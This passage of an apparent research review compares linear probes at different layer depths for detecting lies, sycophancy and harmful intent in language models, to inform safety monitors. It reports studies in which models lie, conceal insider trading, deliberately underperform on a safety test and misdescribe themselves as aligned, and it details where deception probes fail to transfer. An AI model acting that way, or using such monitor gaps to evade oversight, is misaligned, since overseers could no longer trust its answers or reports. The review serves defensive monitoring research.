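Cacioli also replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". The gain from the boundary term was negligible when the prompt gave no order for the words (−0.023 to +0.004) and small when a preamble stated the order (0.004 to 0.017). With the order stated, Phi's activations followed it almost perfectly (correlation 0.97), but the gain was only 0.007, compared with 0.087 for real numbers. A model can evidently represent an ordered scale without splitting it into categories.

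The temperature test matters more for monitoring because "hot" and "cold" are categories of meaning, and the format of the numerals doesn't change at the boundary between them. For example, 21 and 23 fall on opposite sides but both have two digits. A lie and an honest answer can also have the same format, or even be the same word. Cacioli used 18 temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary at about 22°C, and adding the boundary term made the average fit worse in every model. If categories of meaning generally behave this way, the geometry at 10 and 100 gives no reason to expect a sharp boundary around lies or harmful requests.

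That conclusion would go beyond the evidence, partly because the boundary between hot and cold depends on context. A temperature of 25°C is cold for a bath but warm for a room. The test can also detect only a large effect, because Cacioli fixed the size of the boundary term. A model that separated hot from cold slightly could still fit the distance-only formula better. The results may even show a trace of such a separation. Cacioli placed another false boundary at 43°C, and in four of the six models the term worsened the fit less at the real boundary than at the false one (−0.009 against −0.063 in Qwen). But the two sets covered different temperature ranges, so the comparison is weak.

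The Llama results also cast doubt on whether the effect needs a break in the input. Gemma and Qwen use one token for "9" and two for "10", and Mistral and Phi also need an extra token, so their input changes format at the boundary. Llama 3 uses a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100. Cacioli concludes that the change in the number of characters is enough, but a Llama model receives only an identifier for each token and has to learn from text which numbers behave alike. Even so, Llama's gains at 100 were larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. The base Llama model had nearly the same geometry as the instruction-tuned one, so the grouping probably comes from the original training on text. A learned grouping can apparently produce a boundary, but it is still unclear which groupings do.

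The geometry of a model's activations also predicted its answers poorly. Cacioli asked the five instruction-tuned models to classify each number as having one digit or two, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first or second. Gemma switched sharply at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama shifted gradually but never crossed 50%, and Mistral mostly chose by position. Phi had the largest boundary effect in its activations but could not name the category, and its answers stayed flat at about 50%. Across six models, the steepness of the switch did not predict the strength of the boundary in the activations (correlation −0.14).

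A monitor may therefore get different results from asking a model whether it is lying than from probing its activations, and a clear structure inside the model need not correspond to anything it can report. But the failures may partly reflect the question format. Gemma and Phi placed the boundary differently when Cacioli reworded the question, and answers chosen by their position give little information about what the model represents internally.

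The boundary did affect the output in another task. Cacioli asked the models which of two numbers is larger and recorded the gap between the raw scores of the two answers. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen were right at least 99.9% of the time. Their score gaps were 1% to 8% wider for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs at the same log-distance that did not. The base model also showed this effect, though it could not do the task. Phi did not show the effect. The stretched geometry could be the cause, but the digit count may have given the models a second clue, because a number with more digits is always larger. When Cacioli altered Llama's activations directly, changes to the layers with the clearest geometry had little effect on the score gap.

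Near-perfect accuracy also ruled out the planned discrimination test, because a model that makes no errors cannot do better at the boundary than elsewhere. Cacioli lists three signs of categorical perception. All six models showed the stretched distances, two showed sharp identification, and none could show a discrimination peak higher than the names predict.

### Why the effect fades before the output

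In all six models, the boundary effect appeared in the middle layers and was absent in the early and late ones. Cacioli also writes in the discussion that the effect strengthens with depth, which matches these results only from the early to the middle layers. In the image classifiers, by contrast, the last layers were the most categorical.

The difference makes sense if the final layers mainly represent the upcoming output. For an image classifier, that output is the category. A language model is likely to predict the same kind of word, such as "cases", after "Approximately 9" or "Approximately 10", so distinguishing the two numbers in its last layers would help little. This would explain the late decline but not the absence of the effect in early layers. Cacioli proposes that the break is already present in the embeddings and that later layers amplify it. If so, the early layers should show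 at least a weak version.

Continuous structure can fade in a similar way. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave Llama, Gemma and Qwen models descriptions of colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions. At each layer they compared the distances between activations with human judgements of similarity. The activations for colours, which were given only as codes such as #9B081A, formed a circle like the human colour wheel. The match was best in the early-middle layers and weakened later, with a brief rebound in Qwen. Tones formed a smooth arc with no separate clusters. The arrangement of emotions held up better in the late layers than those of the other three domains.

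A probe might still recover the colour from a layer that matches human judgements less well, because the layer may hold the same information in a different arrangement. Singh and Chopra did not train probes to test this. However, their curves also decline for smooth scales without boundaries, which makes it harder to attribute the late decline in Cacioli's experiment to something peculiar to categories.

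### Values and categories in the periodic table

*Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) compared continuous and categorical readings of the same activations. An element's period is its row in the table, and its group is its column, numbered from 1 to 18. A linear probe can either estimate each number as a continuous value or classify it as one of the possible values. Lei and Cooper trained both kinds of probe at each layer of three Llama models, using prompts such as "The atomic number of Al is" for the first 50 elements.

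The probes that estimated values did well in the middle layers, sometimes better than at the final layer. The probes that chose classes were less accurate in the middle layers, where they identified about 70% of periods and 60% of groups, compared with nearly 100% at the final layer. In a middle layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, most of the errors were near misses, such as choosing a neighbouring group.

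The two results are compatible, because a small error in the value is enough to change the class. Suppose a probe estimates the period with normally distributed errors of about half a period and then rounds to the nearest whole number. For these 50 elements, it would explain 81% of the variance in the value but assign only about 73% of them to the right period. The middle layers thus contain an element's approximate position, but not precisely enough for a linear probe to separate adjacent classes. For a coarse distinction such as metal or non-metal, they did as well as the final layers or better. A monitor that only has to separate lies from honest answers may also need only a coarse distinction.

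A simple explanation for the sharpening in the late layers is that the model is about to write the number. Lei and Cooper's results with questions such as "What is the atomic number of Al?", after which the next token is typically "The" rather than the number, support this explanation. Probes recovered the attributes less well from these questions than from the unfinished sentences, and the difference grew significantly over the last 40% of the layers in 12 of 15 combinations of model and attribute.

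The second result concerns how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3.1 has a single token for "12", while Llama 2 splits it into "1" and "2", so ten of the 18 groups begin with the same token in Llama 2. Probes identified the group less than 40% of the time in Llama 2, compared with more than 80% in the similarly sized Llama 3.1. The two models did about equally well when the probe estimated the group as a value. Lei and Cooper suggest that the difference in tokens explains the gap. If so, this fits the theory's prediction that language models sharpen the boundaries between next tokens.

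Deception probes often target something the model is not about to write. Lei and Cooper tested a closely similar case by probing for one attribute while the prompt asked for another. At about 50% depth, probes still recovered the unrequested attribute fairly easily, and did better than at the element's own token before the prompt had named any attribute. From 60% depth onwards, the gap between requested and unrequested attributes widened, significantly in 14 of 15 combinations. Linear probes cannot show whether these layers discard the unrequested attribute or only encode it less linearly.

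### A late decision that keeps the detail

Continuous quantities can remain in a network even after it forms a sharp category from them near the output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

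After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The curve keeps neighbouring counts close together while giving 150 values enough room to remain distinct. Its precision is still limited, since probes trained to pick the exact count were typically off by about five characters. Replacing the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this representation.

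Attention heads in later layers compare the count with the line width to estimate the space left. At about 90% of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the space left, r, and the length of the next word, n, along nearly perpendicular directions. The line should break when n − r is positive. Because n − r is a weighted sum of the two quantities, a flat boundary can separate "break" from "continue" without further computation. Such a boundary reached an AUROC of 0.91 on real text, even though they derived it from averages in only three dimensions.

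The decision and the two quantities behind it were therefore readable at 90% depth, where the averages were still ordered by those quantities. By that depth, at least, the model had not collapsed all the cases of "break" into one point. Unlike a lie, the line break is itself the next token, which favours a late reading.

Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with their first probes, and later concluded that they had trained the probes on quantities the model did not represent cleanly. They found the right quantities by tracing which internal features contributed to predicting a line break. Searching across layers with probes trained on the original quantities could have wrongly suggested that the information was missing.

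### How far to trust a ranking of layers

The best layer in a study can also depend on how the researcher prepares the activations. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 single-layer probes to recognise 16 task categories in four instruction-tuned models. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable at earlier layers than others. In Mistral-7B, accuracy dropped in the late layers.

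The broad pattern was consistent across the models, but the exact rankings changed with the scaling of the activations. Bouwens normally standardised the activations, which puts them on a common scale. The ranking from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with the original ranking, and the correlation was 0.101 when each example's vector was scaled to the same length. The study used 215 prompts, or about 13 per category, and had an 80% chance of detecting a rank correlation between models only if it was about 0.65 or higher. Bouwens therefore reports early, middle and late phases and does not name a best layer. With so few prompts, a different choice of scaling could easily remove an advantage of layer 14 over layer 16.

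## Deception probes compared at different depths

Researchers disagree about the depth at which deception is easiest to read, favouring layers anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds of the way through the network. This is partly because each study labels different things as deception, and some of these become readable in earlier layers than others.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

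Boxo and colleagues gave models a question with two answers and told them which one to argue for. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and covered subjects such as marketing, nutrition and international law. The prompt allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. They labeled arguments for the wrong answer deceptive and arguments for the right one honest. The probe read only the last token because combining several tokens gave worse results.

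Four of the six models were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two were DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had extra training in written reasoning. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked at about two-thirds of the depth and then declined slightly. Even at the peak, accuracy stayed below 70% for the models under 3 billion parameters. It reached about 80% for the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and about 90% for the larger DeepSeek model.

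Probes may score badly at every layer of a small model because the model does not know which answer is right, so its argument does not contradict any belief. Boxo and colleagues filtered the questions and checked that each argument defended the assigned answer, but these steps do not show what the model believed.

To find out how many directions carry the signal, they trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this many times. Removing a probe direction w of length 1 from an activation h means replacing h with h − (w·h)w. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only after nearly 100 in the largest Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

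This shows that deleting one direction would not hide the signal from a newly trained probe, but the larger models need not have 100 separate representations of deception. Suppose one activation equals y + n and another equals n, where y is +1 for a deceptive argument and −1 for an honest one, and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first and recovers y exactly. Removing its direction leaves only the sum, y + 2n, which still predicts y better than chance, so the procedure finds two directions for a single signal.

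The prompts for both kinds of argument differed only in the answer they named, so the probe could not succeed by detecting an instruction to deceive. But the prompt openly assigns a side, as in a school debate, so the model hides nothing from whoever wrote the prompt. Boxo and colleagues doubt that such arguments capture true deception, partly because the prompting is explicit. Their curve shows where a model represents that it has just defended a wrong answer. A model that conceals a fact for its own purposes may represent something different, at a different depth.

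### Probes trained on an honest or deceptive persona

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) chose a much shallower layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They inserted simple factual statements as the model's answers and used a system prompt to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe read all but the last five tokens of each answer. It might read "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false, so it had to detect the effect of the persona.

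They compared trained probes and chose layer 22, at 27.5% of the depth. The probe detected deception in very different settings, such as when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test, with AUROCs of at least 0.96. However, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that it also sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

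*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeated the design on Llama-3.1-8B and compared all 32 layers. The cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 (34% to 63% of the depth). It was exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13, and the study used layer 12. These ten layers all scored so close to 1 that the training data can't be used to determine which would work best on new kinds of deception.

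The new kinds were the harder test. One set has an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios. Both versions contain the same answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes it deceptive. This set resembles the training data, and the best probe scored 0.992 on it. In a set of role-plays, the background stays the same and the answer is either honest or deceptive. The best probe scored only 0.706 on these, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on the same role-plays with their larger model. The difference in model size could plausibly explain the gap, but the two probes also read different depths, and the newer study did not try the role-plays at other layers.

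In the same study, probes for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, worked best at a deeper layer, with AUROC peaking at 0.940 at layer 19, or 59% of the depth. To recognise sycophancy, a model has to combine what the reply says with whether the user's claim is true. A probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of about 0.86 (0.71 plus half of 0.29), because 29% of the replies that were not sycophantic agreed with a true claim.

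A lie is a mismatch between belief and statement, so identifying one also requires a comparison. Identifying the persona requires no comparison because the system prompt states it. This could explain why probes can read the persona so early, while probes for sycophancy and arguments for wrong answers peak at around 60% depth or later. The explanation is tentative because the studies also use different models and read different tokens.

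### Four kinds of lie at two depths

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested how well probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, transfer to other kinds of lie. The training examples included plain fabrications from DolusChat, and the test examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by open-weight models. They trained separate probes at 20% of the depth, where the benchmark's creators had read activations, and at 66%, near the peak that Boxo and colleagues had found.

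The test covered four kinds of lie:

- *Claimed identity.* The model tries to convince the user that it has a property contrary to how it normally describes itself.
- *Kept secret.* The model has learned the user's gender in training, along with an instruction to keep it secret, and denies knowing it.
- *Wrong answers under harm pressure.* The user states a harmful purpose, such as building a biological weapon, and asks a multiple-choice question. The model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives.
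- *Denied knowledge.* The user again states a harmful purpose and asks only whether the model knows the answer. The model says that it does not, although it does.

The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of probe. The transferred probes are logistic probes trained on other lies. For the last two columns, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half to get an optimistic upper bound.

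| Kind of lie | Transferred, 20% depth | Transferred, 66% depth | Trained within the set, 20% depth | Trained within the set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kept secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

At the deeper layer, the transferred probes did better on claimed identity and the kept secret, but much worse on wrong answers under harm pressure. They failed at both depths on denied knowledge.

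The first row needs a caveat. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used the same benchmark in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They noted that its released version has no Mistral data for claimed identity, because the benchmark's creators could not establish a consistent self-description for that model. If the first row's transcripts came from another model, the lies in them may not contradict anything that Mistral believes.

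### Whether the deeper layer loses the signal

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies told under harm pressure are easier to detect in earlier layers because deeper layers may erase the surface features that linear probes rely on. But a probe that had lost its signal would have an AUROC near 0.5. The AUROC of 0.31 at 66% depth means the probe's ranking is reversed, and reversing its scores would give 0.69, slightly better than the 0.64 at the shallower layer. For denied knowledge, reversing the scores would give 0.86 and 0.87.

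The drop to 0.31 is too large to be sampling error. Goyal and colleagues count 195 lies and 697 honest answers for Mistral in this set, which would give each AUROC a standard error of about 0.02. The drop also isn't specific to logistic probes, since three other types of probe fell from 0.62–0.64 to 0.31–0.32.

An operator could not simply reverse the scores, because doing so would also turn the 0.84 for claimed identity into 0.16. The operator would need to know in advance what kind of lie to expect. The reversed ranking does show that the activations at 66% depth still differ systematically between lies and honest answers.

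The probes trained within each set show the same pattern. Their AUROC rises with depth from 0.75 to 0.82 for wrong answers and from 0.94 to 0.95 for denied knowledge. On half the data, the standard error for wrong answers would be about 0.03, so part of that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that deeper probes do worse.

However, Moustafa and colleagues applied these probes to text added after the reply, not to the reply itself. They appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, and probed the final token. In a transformer, the vector for that token at 66% depth draws on what shallower layers computed for the reply, so it could contain information about deception that the reply's own vectors no longer held at that depth. The follow-up question may also prompt the model to compute something it had not computed while replying.

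At similar depths, a monitor could find either the truth or a lie, depending on which token it reads. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. They applied the model's output step to the vectors of intermediate layers to see which word each vector made most likely. At the question mark, the late layers gave a high probability to the true answer, "Canberra". A few tokens later, just before the reply began, they made lies such as "Sydney" most likely.

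Goyal and colleagues avoided the follow-up question by averaging activations over the tokens of the reply. They also used Mistral, but trained their probes on instructed lies, in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive and it gives a wrong verdict on a statement that it normally judges correctly. The probes initially took as input the text and a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The researchers then added activations from 97% of the depth, followed by 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 20%.

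On new statements, the AUROC was 0.80 with the text alone, 0.96 with the layer at 97% depth added, and 0.99 with all the layers. Much of the remaining gap came from shrinking each activation vector to 256 numbers. A logistic probe given the full vector at 97% depth, along with the text and probabilities, reached 0.994. The equivalent figures for the other three models that Goyal and colleagues tested were at least 0.998.

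These results make a sharp decline in the last third of the network unlikely, at least for instructed lies. They do not contradict the prediction that a lying "False" and an honest "False" move closer together near the output, because the replies were one or two sentences long and the probe could use every token. They also do not show how well the layer at 20% depth would do alone, because each new probe kept all the layers used by the previous ones.

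When Goyal and colleagues applied their probes to the other lies without retraining, the AUROC on Mistral fell to 0.47 for wrong answers under harm pressure and 0.68 for denied knowledge. The probes' input included the layer at 20% depth as well as deeper ones, so it would have contained any signal that was clear at 20% but lost in the deeper layers. But the training examples did not teach the probes to use such a signal for these lies.

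Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 examples raised Mistral's AUROC on instructed lies from 0.90 to 0.99, but lowered the AUROC for wrong answers under harm pressure by an average of 0.16 across the probes that used activations. The activations were the same throughout, so the extra examples must have fitted the probes more closely to something specific to instructed lies.

### Why a ranking might reverse

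The denied-knowledge set offers some clues about what the probes learned instead. Goyal and colleagues count 697 lies in Mistral's data, all of them denials such as "I don't know the answer to the question." Of the 1,661 honest replies, 1,073 are sincere denials, given when the model had not shown that it knew the answer, and the rest include affirmations such as "Yes."

A probe that only scored "Yes" as more deceptive than "I don't know" would have an AUROC of 0.32, because it would score every lie below each honest "Yes" and level with each sincere denial. The transferred probe at 20% depth had an AUROC of 0.14. If Moustafa and colleagues used the same replies, their probe must also have scored most sincere denials as more deceptive than the lies, with an AUROC of at most about 0.22 among the denials alone.

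In a sincere denial, unlike a lying one, the model does not know the answer. One possible explanation is that the probe learned to respond to missing knowledge, which may often accompany a fabrication. It would then give sincere denials high scores and lying ones low scores. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by running the same probe on honest answers to easy and hard questions.

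Moustafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge. Goyal and colleagues' results count against this. On the same model and kind of lie, their probes scored 0.68 overall and 0.69 among the denials alone. Their probes also used text and several layers, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the reversal seems to depend on how the researchers trained the probe, so it may not be a fixed property of the lie.

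Natarajan and colleagues found a similar gap in another model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained and tested a separate probe within each of ten deception datasets, using a layer at about half the model's depth, and nine of the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. A probe trained on the standard honest and deceptive personas averaged only 0.689 across the same ten datasets. Probes trained within a dataset can rely on its quirks, such as wording that happens to differ between lies and honest answers, so their scores may overstate what the model represents about lying. But the activations contained far more usable information than the persona-trained probe extracted.

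For the lies in these studies, the probes' failure to transfer explains the poor results better than lost information does. Different training data may not solve the problem for every model. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes that rely on signs of inner conflict can miss models that endorse their harmful behaviour.

### Types of lie as a test of compression

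If deeper layers compress the category of lies, different types of lie should become harder to tell apart there. Researchers could test this directly by training probes at several depths to classify lies by type, or to estimate how far a statement departs from the truth. No published study appears to have done so.

Moustafa and colleagues come closest. They trained separate lie-detection probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from DolusChat, at 20% and 66% of the network's depth. They then compared how well each probe detected the four kinds of lie in Liars' Bench. They also trained probes on a mixture of all three DolusChat types, and others without any DolusChat examples. The table shows which training set gave the highest AUROC.

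| Kind of lie tested | Best training set at 20% depth | Best training set at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Kept secret | No DolusChat examples | No DolusChat examples |
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denied knowledge | Omission | Omission |

The results are some evidence that the three types remain distinct at 66% depth. If this deeper layer had merged them completely, probes trained on each type should have performed about equally well there, but they did not. The mixture was also never the best choice at either depth.

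This evidence is weak because each probe only had to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, not omissions from exaggerations. The three training sets may also have differed in topic, wording or difficulty, and any of these could lead to different probes even if the model represented all lies alike. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests, so some of the changes in the ranking may be noise.

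Huan and colleagues studied a related distinction, between lies and hallucinations. Both are wrong answers, but a hallucination is a failed attempt to answer correctly. They plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for true answers, hallucinations and lies along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the first few layers, the groups overlapped. Between about layers 4 and 10, the lies began to separate from the other two groups. In later layers, true answers and hallucinations also became more distinct, though some overlap remained.

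Deeper layers therefore seem to distinguish more finely among wrong answers. But the lies came from prompts that explicitly asked for a falsehood, while the hallucinations came from prompts that asked for the truth, so the deeper layers may have separated two instructions instead of two kinds of error. Different instructions can't explain the difference between true answers and hallucinations, because both came from prompts that asked for the truth.

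In the same study, Huan and colleagues derived separate directions for white and malicious lies, and for lies that state a falsehood and lies that leave something out. Adding one of these directions to the activations changed the type of lie the model told. This suggests that the middle layers distinguish the types, but they did not measure how accurately a probe could classify them at each depth.

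Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception and tested each one on synthetic examples of every type. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained for that type was among the three best at detecting it. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. The scores from the probe for counterfeit evidence were less similar to the others.

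One would expect such high correlations if the model compressed different types of deception together. They could also arise because the probes all learned from the same kind of contrast, between honest and dishonest instructions. These comparisons used a single layer, so they cannot show whether the types become harder to distinguish with depth.

### How much the choice of layer matters

Natarajan and colleagues also compared the effect of the layer with the effects of other choices in training a probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, tokens and layers. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

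| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In each pair of prompts, one tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive while it processes the training statements. Some pairs only vary the wording, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies". Others target a type of deception, such as concealing relevant context or inventing sources.

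Because variance is a squared quantity, shares of variance exaggerate the difference between the effects of the prompts and the layer on AUROC. The prompts still clearly mattered more, with a standard deviation about 5 times that of the layer in Gemma (the square root of 70.6/2.7) and about 3.5 times in Llama.

The choice of prompts made a large difference on one test set, in which a model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. With the standard persona prompts, the AUROC was 0.374, another reversed ranking. With prompts about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one, it rose to 0.697 at the same layer. Natarajan and colleagues picked these prompts after seeing the test results, so someone building a monitor might not have found them in advance. Across all ten sets, picking the best type-specific probe in this way raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while a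 single probe chosen on separate validation data reached 0.721.

In one example, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing and had to say whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

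The small share for layers applies only to the range they tested. In Gemma, they compared layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie between about half and three-quarters of the depth. Accuracy often changes little over this range, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Including the early layers, where Boxo and colleagues found accuracy near chance, would have increased the share. Also, 7 of the 57 pairs in the study concern behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking or protecting privacy. If any of the 2,000 probes were trained on those pairs, part of the 70.6% reflects the difference between prompts about deception and prompts about something else.

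## Harmful-intent probes compared at different depths

"Harmful" is at least as ambiguous a label as "deceptive", because it can describe the user's request, the model's response or the model's description of itself. A harmful request need not lead to a harmful response, since the model may refuse it. If a model gives dangerous medical advice and then calls itself safe and trustworthy, the response is harmful but the self-description isn't. Probes for these three properties work best at different depths. Some studies combine the properties. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, are trained on labels that cover the whole exchange between user and model.

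### Requests

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed requests through every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reading the last token of the prompt. At each layer ℓ they calculated the direction that best separates harmful from safe prompts:

v_ℓ ∝ S_ℓ⁻¹ (μ_harm − μ_safe)

Here μ_harm and μ_safe are the average activations of the two classes, and S_ℓ measures how much activations vary within each class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which prompts differ for other reasons, such as length or wording. Mohammad and Bayazıt then measured how closely a prompt's activation vector h_ℓ lines up with this direction:

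p_ℓ = h_ℓ·v_ℓ / (‖h_ℓ‖ ‖v_ℓ‖)

This projection is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The average projection for harmful prompts started near zero, rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, and ended at roughly 0.4 or higher, while the average for benign prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero. Three other models showed the same pattern.

Detection depends on how much the projections vary as well as on their average, so a rising average doesn't necessarily mean harm is getting easier to detect. Suppose harmful prompts average 0.02 at an early layer and 0.40 at a late one, benign prompts average zero at both, and the standard deviation for both kinds of prompt is half the harmful average at each layer. The harmful average rises twentyfold, but with Gaussian scores the AUROC is 0.92 at both layers.

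Detection improved with depth, but less than the curve suggests. Mohammad and Bayazıt report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of cases a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On Llama, F1 was 80.4 using only the first 10 layers, 84.2 using layers 11 to 21, and 84.9 using the remaining layers.

The projection's path across layers can add information to a single reading. Two prompts may have the same projection at the last layer even though one rose steadily and the other jumped at the end. Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier summarises the path in seven numbers, including the final projection, the total rise, the share of steps that go up, and the first layer at which the projection passes a threshold. On Llama, F1 was 84.7 with the final projection alone, 85.5 with the best single layer and 86.3 with the full path. Using the full path instead of the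 best single layer raised F1 by 1.3 points in Mistral-7B and 0.8 in OLMo2-7B. The largest gain in OLMo2-7B, from 96.5 to 98.4, was on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this gain to jailbreaks revealing their intent gradually. But the intent emerges over the course of the text, not across layers, and the last token can draw on the whole prompt from the first attention layer onwards. Jailbreaks also passed the threshold earlier than direct harmful requests, at layer 7.4 on average compared with 14.2. A distinctive style, such as a long role-play, would explain more simply why they passed it so early.

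Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, also found better detection in deeper layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer of a Llama 3 model on 3,600 examples from a collection of jailbreak attacks and tested it on 400 others. Accuracy was as low as 76% in the shallow layers, passed 90% after layer 15 and peaked at 93% at layer 28. With 400 test examples, these figures have standard errors of one to two percentage points, so the rise over the later layers is small compared with the noise. Zhang and colleagues do not state clearly whether "harmful" marks the intent behind a prompt or the success of the attack. If it marks success, their results are more informative about responses than about requests.

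*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for detecting posts about self-harm performed best even later, at 93% to 97% of the depth. On the more cleanly labelled of two datasets, the best AUROC ranged from 0.923 to 0.972 across four models. These posts are not requests for help with something harmful, so the result may not apply to probes for misuse.

### Responses and self-descriptions

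Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, produced six such models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance, sport, law and security.

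They used a second model to score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as harmful. They also asked the fine-tuned models to assess themselves, for example as aligned or misaligned. They trained linear probes for both properties at every eighth layer of the 64, using activations averaged over the tokens in the model's answer.

The probes for harmful behaviour had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95, which peaked around layers 32 to 48 (50% to 75% of the depth) and declined slightly towards the end. The probes for self-assessment had AUROCs above 0.9 from layer 8 (12.5% of the depth) onward, with little variation.

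The probe could succeed this early by detecting the wording of the answer rather than a self-assessment formed by layer 8. It read the tokens of the answer, and some of the questions asked for a choice between two labels or for a number. Even a very early layer can distinguish "misaligned" from "aligned", and that word determines the probe's label. Recognising harmful medical advice, by contrast, requires combining many words. Reading the last token before the answer would test whether the self-assessment is available before the model writes it.

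The directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, and a probe trained on one did not reliably predict the other. The two tasks used different questions, which could account for some of the difference. But the models' descriptions of themselves also did not match their behaviour. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten responses to each question, the models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Yet when asked which of two AI systems they resembled, these models always chose the aligned one, so a monitor that read only self-description could miss the harmful behaviour in all three.

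*Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels a harmful question as harmful when it appears alone or with a helpful answer, but as harmless when a refusal follows it. The paper compares probes at layers 1, 32 and 64 of QwQ-32B while the model works as a research agent that searches the web in several steps and writes a report.

At layer 1, the harmfulness scores were uniformly high. The classes became easier to separate between layers 32 and 64, and differences between the stages of the task emerged. At layer 64, where the probe had a test accuracy of 91%, the agent's web-search role scored close to neutral and its writing role scored as harmful. (Whether a model that recognises harm also refuses is a separate question.)

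The runs started from harmful queries, so the high scores at layer 1 could mean that the probe had correctly picked up alarming words, or that it gives high scores to any text unlike its training data. Running the agent on harmless queries would distinguish the two explanations.

### Why the curves have different shapes

| Study | What the label marks | Tokens read | Model | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
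| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Harmful request | Last token of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Projection rises to the last layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harm in jailbreak data | Last token | Llama 3 | Accuracy peaks at layer 28 |
| *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* | Post about self-harm | Last token of the post | Four models | AUROC peaks at 93–97% depth |
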